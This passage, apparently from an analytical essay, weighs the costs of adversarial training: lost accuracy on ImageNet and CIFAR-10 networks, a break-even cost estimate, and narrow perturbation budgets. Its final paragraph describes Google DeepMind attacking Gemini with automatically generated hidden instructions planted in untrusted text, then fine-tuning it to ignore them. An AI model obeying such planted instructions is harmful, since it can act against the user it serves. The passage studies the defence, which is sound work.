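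Lost accuracy is probably a bigger deterrent than GPU-hours for those who do consider adversarial training, because users encounter the extra mistakes even if nobody attacks the system. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 classified 78.91% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly after standard training and 62.32% after adversarial training. Free training, with a much smaller perturbation budget of 2, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 64.4%.

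In the break-even example, the loss of accuracy can cost much more than the extra training. Suppose a GPU classifies 1,000 images per second and costs 2 dollars an hour. The 300 extra GPU-hours of training then cost 600 dollars. In 3,000 GPU-hours the network classifies 10.8 billion images, and a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy means about 1.1 billion additional errors. If each error costs a millionth of a dollar, the errors cost about 1,100 dollars, more than the 600 dollars for the extra training.

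The two explanations overlap, however, because more compute can recover some of the lost accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which took much more compute to train, scores 93.68% and is also far more robust. If a robust network trained with little compute isn't accurate enough, the underlying problem may therefore be a lack of compute. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST lists adversarial training among the main defences against altered inputs, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data and requires a lot of compute.

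The defence also protects against only a narrow range of changes, a problem that compute doesn't solve as easily. A network trained at a budget of 4 learns to withstand changes of up to 4 levels in each pixel, but a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by much more than that. Bhat and colleagues would also like robustness to rain and snow, but they use the $\ell_\infty$ limit because nobody has a good mathematical definition of such changes. A company worried about stickers or bad weather may reasonably decide that the standard defence doesn't meet its needs, even if training were free.

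Google DeepMind adopted adversarial training to defend Gemini against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacking Gemini models with automatically generated hidden instructions, then fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 on such examples to ignore the instructions and carry on with the user's request. The threat is concrete because the model reads untrusted text and can act on a user's behalf. Fine-tuning is usually a small share of total training compute, and learning to ignore planted instructions probably harms usefulness less than learning to refuse. The threat is greater than for most image classifiers, and the training overhead and side effects are smaller, so this case can't show which of these differences matters most for adoption.
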